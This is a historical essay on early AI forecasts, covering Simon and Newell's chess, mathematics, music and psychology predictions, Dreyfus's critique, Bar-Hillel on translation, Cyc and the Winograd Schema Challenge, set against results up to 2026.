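Simon admitted there were still very few successful heuristic programs. One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and a competent judge had told Simon the result was aesthetically interesting.

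The strongest evidence was the Logic Theorist, which Simon and Newell had written with Cliff Shaw, a RAND Corporation programmer. They had meant to start with chess. According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), they looked for something simpler and chose logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell derived mathematics from logical axioms. Simon worked through the program by hand on 15 December 1955, and the program proved its first theorem on a computer on 9 August 1956.

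That was theorem 2.01, which states that if p implies its own negation, then p is false. In symbols, it is (p → ¬p) → ¬p. The proof is short:

1. Start from the axiom (p ∨ p) → p: if "p or p" is true, then p is true.
2. Put ¬p in place of p, which gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p.
3. The book defines "p → q" as "¬p ∨ q", so ¬p ∨ ¬p is another way of writing p → ¬p. Replace it, and the theorem appears.

Anyone can check these steps, but a program has to find them among all the axioms and substitutions it could try. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem towards the axioms and used heuristics to choose its next step. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) compares this process to any other kind of discovery, which he regarded as selective search.

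The program eventually proved 38 of the 52 theorems its creators gave it. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that used a systematic procedure instead of heuristics, and it proved all 52 in less than five minutes. Wang's program did better without trying to imitate people, which was an early sign that imitation might not be the best method.

In 1958 Simon, Newell and Shaw repeated the predictions about mathematics and music. They added that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would provide the problem-solving power to simulate such thinking. They thereby committed to heuristic programs like those they were already writing, which makes the method easier to grade.

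The mathematician Richard Bellman criticized the predictions in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, which opens by offering forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", never to make negative predictions. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) took him to mean that their forecasts were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered the three charges in turn.

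### Chess

Chess is difficult because there are so many possible continuations. The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert suggested that a plausible average number of legal moves per position is 30 in chess and 7 in checkers. At those averages, a program that looks six moves ahead, counting both sides, would have to consider 30⁶ sequences in chess, or 729 million, but only 7⁶ in checkers, or about 118,000. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving. They hoped that a program with good heuristics could be about as selective.

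Their own chess program, NSS, ran in 1958. It played legal but poor chess, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. In his memoir of Newell, Simon complained that critics who enjoyed this story had missed the program's purpose, which was to show how selective search could produce intelligent behaviour. That is a fair defence of the program as research, but not of the forecast, which was about winning.

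The other early programs were no better. One at Los Alamos played on a reduced six-by-six board in 1956, and one by Alex Bernstein of IBM played two "passable amateur games" on a full board in 1957. In 1963 Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves described the play of all three programs as mediocre. By the 1967 deadline, the best program, written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, played respectable tournament chess but was nowhere near the championship.

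IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Kasparov's title was not at stake, but Simon had allowed for rules that barred machines from competing. The forecast therefore came true almost thirty years late.

The chess prediction was also mostly wrong about the method. The Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* explains that Deep Blue relied on brute force, examining millions of possible plays every second. It had rules for judging positions, but its strength came from examining far more of them than any person could.

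Even so, Simon and Newell's group contributed to the winning approach. NSS was one of several programs of its time to use alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the decision. Suppose a program has found a safe move and is evaluating another. If one reply to the new move would win the program's queen for nothing, the program can reject that move without examining the other replies. The method chooses a move exactly as good as a full search to the same depth would, and later brute-force programs depended on it. Newell had also noticed that only between 4,000 and 5,000 different legal moves are possible in chess. Laird and Rosenbloom report that a chance discussion of this fact twenty years later led to a chip that tested all those moves at once, for a chess machine called HiTech.

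After Simon's death, Hans Berliner, a chess master and programmer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that anyone would again try to make a program play like a human, since brute force had worked so well. He thought such a program would have required a neural network that learned. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which began with only the rules and trained a neural network by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) reported that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while searching about a thousandth as many positions per second.

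AlphaZero partly vindicates Simon and Newell's view that a good program should search selectively, because its network steers the search toward a few promising moves. But nobody wrote its heuristics, and it still examined tens of thousands of positions a second, while a person considers a few dozen in several minutes.

Simon had also expected success at chess to be part of a broader advance towards machines that could do whatever minds do, and in 1979 Douglas Hofstadter still linked champion-level chess to general intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that a program can play at champion level without general intelligence.

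### Mathematics

The prediction about mathematics required a computer to discover and prove a new and important theorem. A grader might weigh these requirements differently.

An early case shows how easily people could exaggerate a small result. In 1956 Marvin Minsky proposed some rules for proving geometry theorems and tried them by hand on the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. School textbooks usually prove this by drawing an extra line, but Minsky's rules led to comparing the triangle ABC with its mirror image ACB. If AB equals AC, the two triangles have two equal sides and the angle between them in common, so they match, and angle B equals angle C. According to Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, this became a story about a computer inventing an elegant new proof, although no program had yet been written and the proof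 was already known. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

Herbert Gelernter of IBM then used Minsky's heuristics in a program that proved geometry theorems with an ease that Papert thought some high school students could envy. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. They did not, and by 1967 no computer had proved an important new theorem.

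The first good candidate for the predicted theorem came in 1996. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians failed to settle the question for about sixty years. Then EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after a search of about eight days, as he describes in *Solution of the Robbins Problem* (1997). EQP derived new equations from old ones by fixed logical rules, so this was a success for symbolic AI, but not for the imitation of human mathematicians. A lenient grader would call the prediction fulfilled in 1996, 29 years late, but a strict one would object that a person had posed the question and that specialists cared about the answer more than other mathematicians did.

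By 2026 the strict grader had much more evidence to consider. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult unpublished problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Between the two scores, Epoch corrected many errors in the test and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but these changes cannot account for a difference of this size. However, the problems' writers already knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not include a new theorem.

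A release by OpenAI on 6 October 2026 is closer to what Simon and Newell predicted. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. OpenAI says that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors. The results include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for one special class of geometric objects.

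These two groups of manuscripts deserve different levels of confidence. If Lean accepts a proof, its reasoning is very unlikely to contain a mistake, and people mainly need to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. An unformalised proof needs the same slow reading as any other, and hardly anyone could have read 722 manuscripts within days of their release. Lean cannot measure a result's importance. If mathematicians come to regard even one of the checked results as new and important, the task will clearly have been done, some 59 years after the deadline.

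A learned model would then find the proof, and a checker would confirm it using explicit logical rules much like those in *Principia Mathematica*. Simon and Newell did not describe this combination.

### Music

Simon's evidence about music was second-hand. He believed that ILLIAC used the counterpoint of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina, and he relied on one unnamed judge's opinion of the music's quality. His music forecast is also the vaguest of the three about a computer's output, because he did not say how many critics would have to agree or whether they would know that a computer had written the music.

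At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard three pieces in the style of Bach without being told who wrote each one: Bach, a professor, or a program by the composer David Cope. The *New York Times* reported that the listeners took the program's piece for the real Bach. Cope's program recombined patterns it found in a composer's works, so its piece owed a good deal to Bach's own taste.

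Recent music generators learn from large collections of recordings and produce complete songs with vocals. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) asked people to listen to pairs of songs, one made by a person and one by users of Suno, a commercial generator, and to identify the generated song. The researchers randomly varied whether the two songs were similar. Listeners were more accurate when they were, and often mentioned the vocals and technical flaws. Studies that pair songs at random may therefore underestimate how well people can detect generated music.

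These experiments measure whether people can tell generated music from human music, whereas Simon's prediction was about artistic value. A listener may mistake a dull generated song for a human one because many human songs are also dull. A critic might recognise a piece as a computer's work and still admire it. A better test would have critics rate the artistic value of unlabelled pieces, some by the machine and some by respected composers, and compare the ratings.

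Computers have probably achieved the musical task, at least for critics willing to judge the music without asking who made it, though it is impossible to give a firm date. Music generators now learn from examples instead of following rules of counterpoint. Their output depends so heavily on the human music they learned from that it is unclear what their success shows about creativity.

### Psychology

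The fourth prediction was about psychologists rather than computers. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a theory to predict how well a person would do on a given task, explain which processes the person used and what mechanisms carried them out, and predict incidental phenomena that accompany problem solving. A program that solved problems using the same steps a person uses would do all of this.

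They tested this idea by asking people to think aloud. In 1957 Simon and Newell drew the main mechanism of their next program, the General Problem Solver, from the transcript of one person working on logic problems. The program compares the current situation with the goal, finds a difference, and applies an operation that usually reduces differences of that kind. They then compared the program's steps with people's reports.

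The program's steps matched the subject's well only in places. One rule of the logic allowed both A and B to be inferred from "A and B". The subject drew both inferences together, while the program considered them in separate cycles. At another point the subject corrected an earlier step, and nothing in the program corresponded to that. Newell and Simon reported both discrepancies and thought that further mechanisms could account for them. Dreyfus argued that they revealed a kind of thinking that was not search at all. Whoever was right, the episode shows the value of writing theories as programs, because such discrepancies would have been much harder to find with a vaguer theory.

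By 1967, few psychologists had followed Simon and Newell in stating their theories as programs. Computational models have since become common in the study of memory, learning and decision-making, and Newell spent his last decade on Soar, a program he offered as a candidate for a single theory of the mind. But much of psychology, including most work on personality and social behaviour, still states its theories in ordinary words. The share of theories that fit the prediction depends on what counts as a theory and on how generously one reads the prediction's second half, since almost any claim about memory could be reworded as a qualitative statement about a program with a memory. On a natural reading, the claim about "most theories" was wrong in 1967 and is still wrong.

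A recent model, Centaur, makes the prediction look more interesting. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made Centaur by further training an existing large language model on the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which over 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. It predicted the choices of people whose data had not been used to train it, and in almost every experiment it was more accurate than the specialised models that psychologists had built.

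Critics, including Bowers and colleagues in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), doubt that Centaur is a theory. In one of Bowers's tests, reported in *Science*, Centaur recalled as many as 256 digits, while people can usually manage about seven. Centaur therefore cannot be remembering digits as people do, however well it predicts their choices in other tasks.

Simon and Newell wanted the same program to predict performance and explain which processes produce it. Centaur predicts performance well but explains those processes poorly, so its success does not fulfil their 1958 forecast. It may still help psychologists find regularities that a proper theory would have to explain.

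### Dreyfus's report of 1965

Dreyfus began his attack on AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), with these four predictions. The RAND Corporation, where Newell had worked, published it that December. Two years before the predictions were due, Dreyfus observed that no chess program could "play even amateur chess". He found that work on games, problem solving, translation and shape recognition had followed the same pattern of early success on easy cases, excited claims, and then stagnation.

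Dreyfus drew his explanation from a chess player who had been asked to think aloud. The player began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and started calculating moves only after that. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the calculation "counting out". He argued that programs could count out, but that a player zeroes in through a vague awareness of the whole board, and that no digital computer had anything like this awareness. He later developed the idea into his argument about relevance.

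Dreyfus did not claim that a computer could never win at chess. He wrote that the impossibility of examining every line of play was "only a practical objection", since in principle a machine could calculate the whole game. But he placed chess among the activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and he expected significant progress to require a completely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only example.

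One of Dreyfus's arguments shows where he went wrong. A chess program has to assess whether a piece is in danger, which depends on what defends the piece, who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is coming. These in turn depend on which other pieces are in danger. Dreyfus concluded that a program must either use crude definitions and play crudely, or refine them until they become circular. But a program can also use a fairly crude definition and search further ahead, an approach that Deep Blue took to an extreme. If the program wrongly rates its rook as safe, a deeper search will find the move that captures it.

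Papert complained at the time that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny ones of the 1950s and never asked what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. Papert's reply is bad-tempered, but he was right on this point, and greater computing capacity decided the issue in chess.

Papert also defended Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of keeping quiet about NSS's failures and then publishing an article in 1962 that made the chess forecast seem almost fulfilled. Papert pointed out that the article described an experiment in which people, not computers, followed written rules for finding checkmates. The paper that called the programs mediocre appeared only four months later, and Dreyfus quoted it. Papert also showed that Dreyfus had quoted Norbert Wiener selectively. Dreyfus cited Wiener's remark that chess machines could answer a master's moves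 correctly into the middle game, but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that they would "commit absurdities" when they went wrong.

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack, and it beat him easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his remark about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that the remark was a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction, and its wording supports him. Still, he had used that fact as evidence that the field was close to a limit, and a program that improved so much within two years weakened that evidence. The game itself proves less than Papert's delight suggests, since it shows only that Mac Hack was better than Dreyfus.

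Papert quotes Dreyfus as writing that current difficulties suggest "the boundary is near", whereas Armstrong and colleagues quote him as writing "the boundary may be near". Armstrong and colleagues rate the report highly under either wording. They think Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons, even though he was an outsider whom AI researchers had good grounds to ignore in 1965. His main fault was to push his claims too far. He did not foresee that researchers would invent new methods, and he advised them to look beyond digital machines.

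One reader of the forum version, *AI prediction case study 2*, thinks this is too generous to Dreyfus. The reader argues that Dreyfus answered "never" to every question about what machines would do, so he was like a classifier that gives every example the same label. If three-quarters of the examples have that label, the classifier will be 75% accurate without having learned anything. The reply in the same discussion is that Dreyfus also gave specific reasons.

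Both points have some force. Anyone who answered "not within ten years" to each prediction would have been right about 1967, and Bellman had objected as early as 1958. Dreyfus's reasons are therefore the better test of his insight, and their record is mixed. His description of zeroing in has held up well. AlphaZero's network picks out promising moves before any counting out begins, which is roughly the division of labour he described. But AlphaZero runs on digital computers, so he was wrong about what such machines could do.

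### Simon's defence

Simon never seems to have been embarrassed by the chess forecast. Berliner, whose tribute appears in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, laughed when he first heard it because he knew too much about chess. NSS had never played a tournament game. When Berliner raised the subject in later years, Simon always answered that science needed such predictions because they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals", and he mentioned Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. Simon continued to support chess computers, including Deep Blue, although they did not play as his work in psychology had led him to expect.

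This defence works better for a goal than for a forecast. Leonardo did not promise that people would be flying within ten years of his drawings. If a date is meant to inspire people, its accuracy hardly matters, but then nobody should use it to decide what to fund or prepare for. In 1957 Simon had supported his dates as one would support a forecast, by citing recent developments and the speed of research.

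It is unclear whether the prediction galvanised anyone. George Baylor, a student and strong chess player whom Simon hired to work on chess programs, recalled that Simon was "stuck with his prediction" and would have liked him to carry on with chess when Baylor moved to another subject. Berliner thought that without people like Simon, probably nobody would have tried to build a program that played in the human style. But he said the success of Greenblatt's program encouraged him to write his first chess program.

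## Common-sense knowledge in translation, Cyc and the Winograd schemas

Chess and logic puzzles need no knowledge beyond their own rules, but a children's story leaves out whatever any child already knows. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that lacking such knowledge would keep machines from translating as well as people do. In 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to type the missing knowledge into a computer, and in 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a reading test that he thought a machine could pass only if it had such knowledge. All three thought of common sense mainly as something that people would have to state explicitly for the machine. Today's language models learned most of their common sense from ordinary text, and researchers still disagree about how much they have.

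### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his argument on a short passage in which a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Many languages have a separate word for each, so a translator has to choose, and any competent translator chooses the playpen without noticing the choice.

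The reader chooses the right meaning of "pen" by knowing that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, a fact that no translation program of the time contained. Grammar doesn't help, since both meanings are nouns, and the rest of the story helps little because it never mentions the size of anything. A programmer could add a rule about boxes and pens, but it would be useless for the next sentence of this kind.

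Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they already have the necessary knowledge. A machine could store the whole book and still have no information about the size of a pen. He also showed that neighbouring words can mislead. A program that takes "pen" to mean a writing pen whenever "inkstand" appears nearby will be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen."

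Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why one couldn't just give the machine the knowledge. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because people know an unlimited number of facts. Anyone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. He accepted that a machine might infer such facts instead of storing them, but nobody had a serious proposal for making it draw an inference when a person would. This is close to the relevance problem that Dennett raised some eighteen years later.

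He thought that partial success had misled the field. Suppose a Russian sentence of twenty words has tens of thousands of possible renderings, and a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three candidates for each of the other four. Only 3⁴, or 81, renderings remain, so the job looks almost finished, but those four words may be the ones that require knowledge of the world. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the rest, and a few per cent to be "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

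Not everyone in the field accepted Bar-Hillel's argument. Masterman (1959), who led a research group on language in Cambridge and had seen the argument before its publication, replied that fully automatic translation was feasible if one asked only for "reasonably idiomatic" results. This doesn't contradict Bar-Hillel, because it lowers the standard. Oettinger (1963) agreed with the main outlines of the critique and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" for the hopes it had disappointed.

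### Machine translators and their editors

Bar-Hillel's claim that "no existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen" was too strong. Current language models interpret the sentence correctly. It has been in print for 66 years, so the models' training data may have included it along with the answer, but the Winograd results below show that learned systems can make the same sort of choice in much less famous sentences.

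Bar-Hillel was partly right about context. Seeing more of the story does not by itself enable a machine to know how big a playpen is. A language model learns this from an enormous amount of other text, in which people put boxes into playpens and ink into pens. Bar-Hillel considered only knowledge that somebody would enter as facts. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the report to which he attached his demonstration, has a section criticising the "Overestimation of Statistics", but statistical learning from text is roughly what eventually worked.

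His more careful claim was that fully automatic translation of professional quality would not arrive in the foreseeable future. He gave no date, but he was right for at least half a century. In 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that a neural network had matched human translators on Chinese news stories, based on the ratings of people who judged one sentence at a time. Another group then asked professional translators to compare whole articles, and the professionals preferred the human versions. Readers can't detect some faults, such as calling the same company by two names, from a single sentence.

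Large language models (LLMs) translate better than the systems of 2018 and can process a whole article at once. Even so, the 2024 findings paper from WMT, the main annual contest in machine translation (MT), is subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". Machines still do worse in languages with little written text to learn from, and a reader who doesn't know the original language can easily miss a fluent mistake in a contract or a medical leaflet.

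Bar-Hillel still wanted a machine to produce a draft, which a human "post-editor" would correct as well as polish. He thought this partly mechanised translation was attainable in the near future. He said he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occurred, and thought they might be rare in scientific texts. But as long as some occurred, a company that promised the quality of a qualified translator would need the editor. Many translators now do this work, which has had its own international standard, ISO 18587, since 2017. The paper's advice on how to organise a translation office has held up better than most forecasts of its time.

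### Cyc and the encyclopedia

Twenty-four years after Bar-Hillel dismissed the universal encyclopedia, Lenat began to build something like it at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, started from a weakness of expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to problems such as diagnosing infections. These programs were "brittle", meaning that they did well on the cases their builders had foreseen and badly on others. People fall back on general knowledge when their specialist knowledge runs out. The programs had none, and Cyc was meant to supply it.

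The Cyc team worked through encyclopedia articles mainly to find the knowledge they left out. John McCarthy had given the team two sentences to practise on, which said that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened. Readers conclude that Wellington was alive and had heard the news, though neither sentence says so. For a program to conclude the same, the team had to enter that people react only to events they are aware of, that they must be alive to be aware of anything, and that news about famous people spreads, especially to their rivals. The rule about fame was needed because readers would not assume that Wellington had heard about the death of, for example, Napoleon's barber.

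They planned to spend about a decade on the project. A one-volume desk encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and they assumed that a lightly trained person could enter a paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, this gives their estimate of 150 person-years. In the autumn of 1985 the average new article needed dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles, because most of what a reader needs would already have been entered.

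Unlike most of the forecasters in this history, they wrote down what would count as failure. If encoding one example of each of the roughly 400 kinds of article was not within reach after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project".

Gryz gives the plan in a different unit, about 100 million assertions entered by hand, and reports that as many as 30 people worked on them at once. Typical entries stated that water flows downhill and that you can't walk through a closed door. After six years the team had entered over a million. In their 1990 halfway report, *CYC*, Lenat and Guha argued that the project might conclude within another five years. According to the abstract of a later progress report, also titled *CYC*, the team had put in a person-century of work by 1995 and had produced about 100,000 general concepts.

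In 1995 Lenat still expected the hand-entered knowledge to be enough for programs that learned and understood language to take over much of the collecting, beginning in the mid-1990s. But people were still writing entries two decades later. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years, at least six times the 1985 estimate, though the two figures may not cover quite the same work. At that average rate, 100 million assertions would take more than 4,000 person-years.

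Gryz calls Cyc's results "rather unimpressive" for the resources used and quotes a 2001 verdict that the project was one of the most controversial undertakings in the history of AI. He adds that a store of facts is useless without a way of applying them, and the attempts to provide one ran into the frame problem. Lenat (1995) wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try". The 1985 article seems more confident. It discusses what to do if each stage fails, but ends with the products that would follow from success.

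Defenders can say that Cyc, unlike a language model, lets anyone trace a conclusion back to the entries it came from and correct a wrong one. Shortly before his death in 2023, Lenat argued with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that combining such explicit reasoning with language models would make the models more trustworthy. That is a reasonable proposal about reliability, but it no longer includes the original claim about learning. The 1985 paper argued that machine learning and language understanding had failed to scale up because they lacked a large base of knowledge, and that without one "it's difficult to learn". Lenat was right that programs needed this knowledge but wrong about where they would have to get it. A language model starts training with random weights and no facts, yet it learns a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, including much of what Lenat's team expected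 to enter by hand.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque wanted a test that would expose a machine without common sense. Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine might count as thinking if a judge could not tell it from a person in conversation. Levesque disliked the deception this requires, and he had seen chatbots get through short conversations on jokes and evasions. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the fuller version of his proposal from 2012, suggest asking simple questions about pairs of sentences like these:

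- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair in 1972 about town councillors and demonstrators.

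Because the sentences come in pairs, a program can't do well by always picking the noun nearest the pronoun. It would answer "suitcase" both times and get one sentence right and the other wrong. So would a program that always picks the subject of the sentence, though it would get the opposite one right. The testers choose one sentence from each pair at random, so any trick that ignores the changed word has an expected score of 50%. To do better, a program has to use the difference between "big" and "small". A person does this by knowing that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too large or the container is too small.

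The Winograd schemas raise another form of Bar-Hillel's problem. In French, a trophy is masculine and a suitcase feminine, so "it" becomes *il* in one sentence and *elle* in the other, and a translator who mistakes the reference will choose the wrong pronoun. Translators who put the schemas into French and Portuguese had to alter some of them because grammatical gender revealed the answer.

Some pairs are too easy. In "The women stopped taking pills because they were pregnant", where the alternate word is "carcinogenic", a program can resolve "they" just because "pregnant" often occurs near "women" in text. When a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, the word "racecar" is a strong hint, so Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They believed such careful choices would make the test "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large body of English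 text "would likely not help much". They called it "wildly implausible" that statistics could switch the answer from one group to the other in Winograd's own pair.

They also thought McCarthy's approach was the most likely to succeed, but wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

### From guessing to 90 per cent

The test was hard at first. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) describes a contest held at an AI conference in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000. Four teams entered six systems. The opening round had 60 questions about pronouns, mostly from published books, and a system needed 90% to win. The best official score was 29 right, or 48.33%. Unexpected punctuation in the files had caused problems for one team's systems, and on corrected files two of them got 35 right, or 58.33%. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd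 Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that when 21 people were tested on a larger pool of such questions, 91% of their answers matched the intended ones.

No system qualified for the second round, which would have used real Winograd schemas. The organisers planned another contest for 2018, but it never took place because the sponsor withdrew, according to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz's web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Most of the 2016 contestants had used hand-entered knowledge and included only what the published examples required.

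Scores then rose quickly. The first result better than chance on the published schemas was 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). In May 2019 a system reached 72.5%, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Both used neural networks that had been trained on large amounts of text. One way to apply such a network to a schema is to replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn ("because the trophy is too big", "because the suitcase is too big") and choose the version to which the network assigns a higher probability. The system that reached 90.1% had also been trained on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar sentences written by paid online workers.

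Access to a large body of English text did help, more than anything else, so the 2012 forecast was wrong on the point that was supposed to make the test difficult.

### Why the test's designers were not convinced

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concede that machines have largely overcome the test but deny that it measured what they had hoped. Davis and his co-author Leora Morgenstern helped design the test, and another co-author, Marcus, had doubted language models for years. They had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but they are unusually frank about their own mistakes.

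They admit, above all, that they assumed a machine would have to solve the problem as people do. People seem to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, so the designers treated success with pronouns as evidence of common sense. Colleagues had warned them. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow task without working on understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

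Davis found that he could write only about three Winograd schemas an hour, because English has many pronoun rules unrelated to meaning. As a result, the collection stayed small and left out large areas of life. Other researchers found that word association alone could answer 37 of the standard 273 questions. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and someone needs to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees.

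That flaw can explain only part of the 90.1% score. A program that got those 37 questions right by association and guessed at the other 236 would score about 57%, almost exactly what the first system to beat chance scored in 2018. A score of 90.1% means 246 right answers. Even if those included all 37 easy questions, the system also got 209 of the remaining 236 right, or 89%.

The evidence about training is more serious. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues scored the models more strictly, removed other hints from the questions and limited training on similar examples, performance fell significantly. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to choose the right explanation for it. A network trained on thousands of pronoun questions may use the fact that big things don't fit in small containers to answer such questions, but fail to use it when asked how to pack a bag. A person who understands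 that fact can use it for both tasks and others.

This is a good argument about the systems of 2019, which were trained specifically for the test. It applies less well to later language models, which answer questions about pronouns, packing and milk without separate training for each. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis does not cover systems without such training, and that systems which solve these schemas might also solve new ones in areas the collection omits. They advised giving up easy marking in the next test, in which a machine could read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions.

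### Coins, water and a rock

The dispute has since moved to tests of that looser kind. In *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, Davis tried problems that need school mathematics and a little knowledge of the world. He concluded that no AI could solve such problems reliably as of May 2023.

George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George gives Harriet 31 cents in exact change, and she gives him back half her pennies. How much does George have now? He starts with 92 cents. He can make 31 cents only with a quarter and six pennies, so Harriet then has ten pennies and returns five. George ends up with 92 − 31 + 5 = 66 cents. The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to work out which coins changed hands and keep track of who has them.

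In the other problem, a cylindrical container 8 cm across holds 200 cubic centimetres of water, and someone places a solid cube of rock, 4 cm on a side, flat on the bottom. How high is the water? The container's base has an area of about 50.3 square centimetres. If the water covers the rock, the two together fill 264 cubic centimetres and reach 264 ÷ 50.3, or about 5.25 cm. That is higher than the rock, so the water does cover it. Nobody needs to be told that the water flows around the rock, which keeps its shape, or that the two can't occupy the same space.

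Davis's verdict on such problems soon became outdated, and his examples from 2023 no longer describe the state of the field. In March 2024 Anthropic reported that its Claude 3 Opus model had solved 95% of GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. Those problems are more like George's coins than the rock in the water, however, and a model that fails one time in twenty is still not reliable in Davis's sense.

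His explanation of the failures is also out of date. He wrote that language models can't plan an answer or go back and correct it because they produce one word at a time. He illustrated this with GPT-4's attempt to prove Fermat's little theorem, which states that if p is prime and does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. GPT-4 claimed that p divides p − 1 and concluded that the remainder is 2. But if a = 2 and p = 3, then aᵖ⁻¹ is 4, which leaves a remainder of 1. Later models write out long trial reasoning before they answer and can abandon a step that fails. The machine-checked proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 are far beyond anything GPT-4 could do.

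Davis had argued that weak common sense might not matter for research in pure mathematics but would matter for applying mathematics to the world. The results of 2026 support the first claim but provide little evidence about the second, because a benchmark such as FrontierMath does not test reasoning about physical objects like rocks or pitchers. A model could get a near-perfect score on it and still make mistakes about them.

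### Does AI still lack common sense?

In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay from around the end of 2024, Marcus and Davis review several hopes for a short cut to common sense and reject them all. One was to simulate the physical world, as video games do. Simulation needs precise information that people usually don't have. For example, someone who sees a hole in a bag of rice can tell that the rice will leak out without knowing the shape of the hole or the number of grains. Another hope was that common sense would emerge from training on enough text, and a third was that it would come from video.

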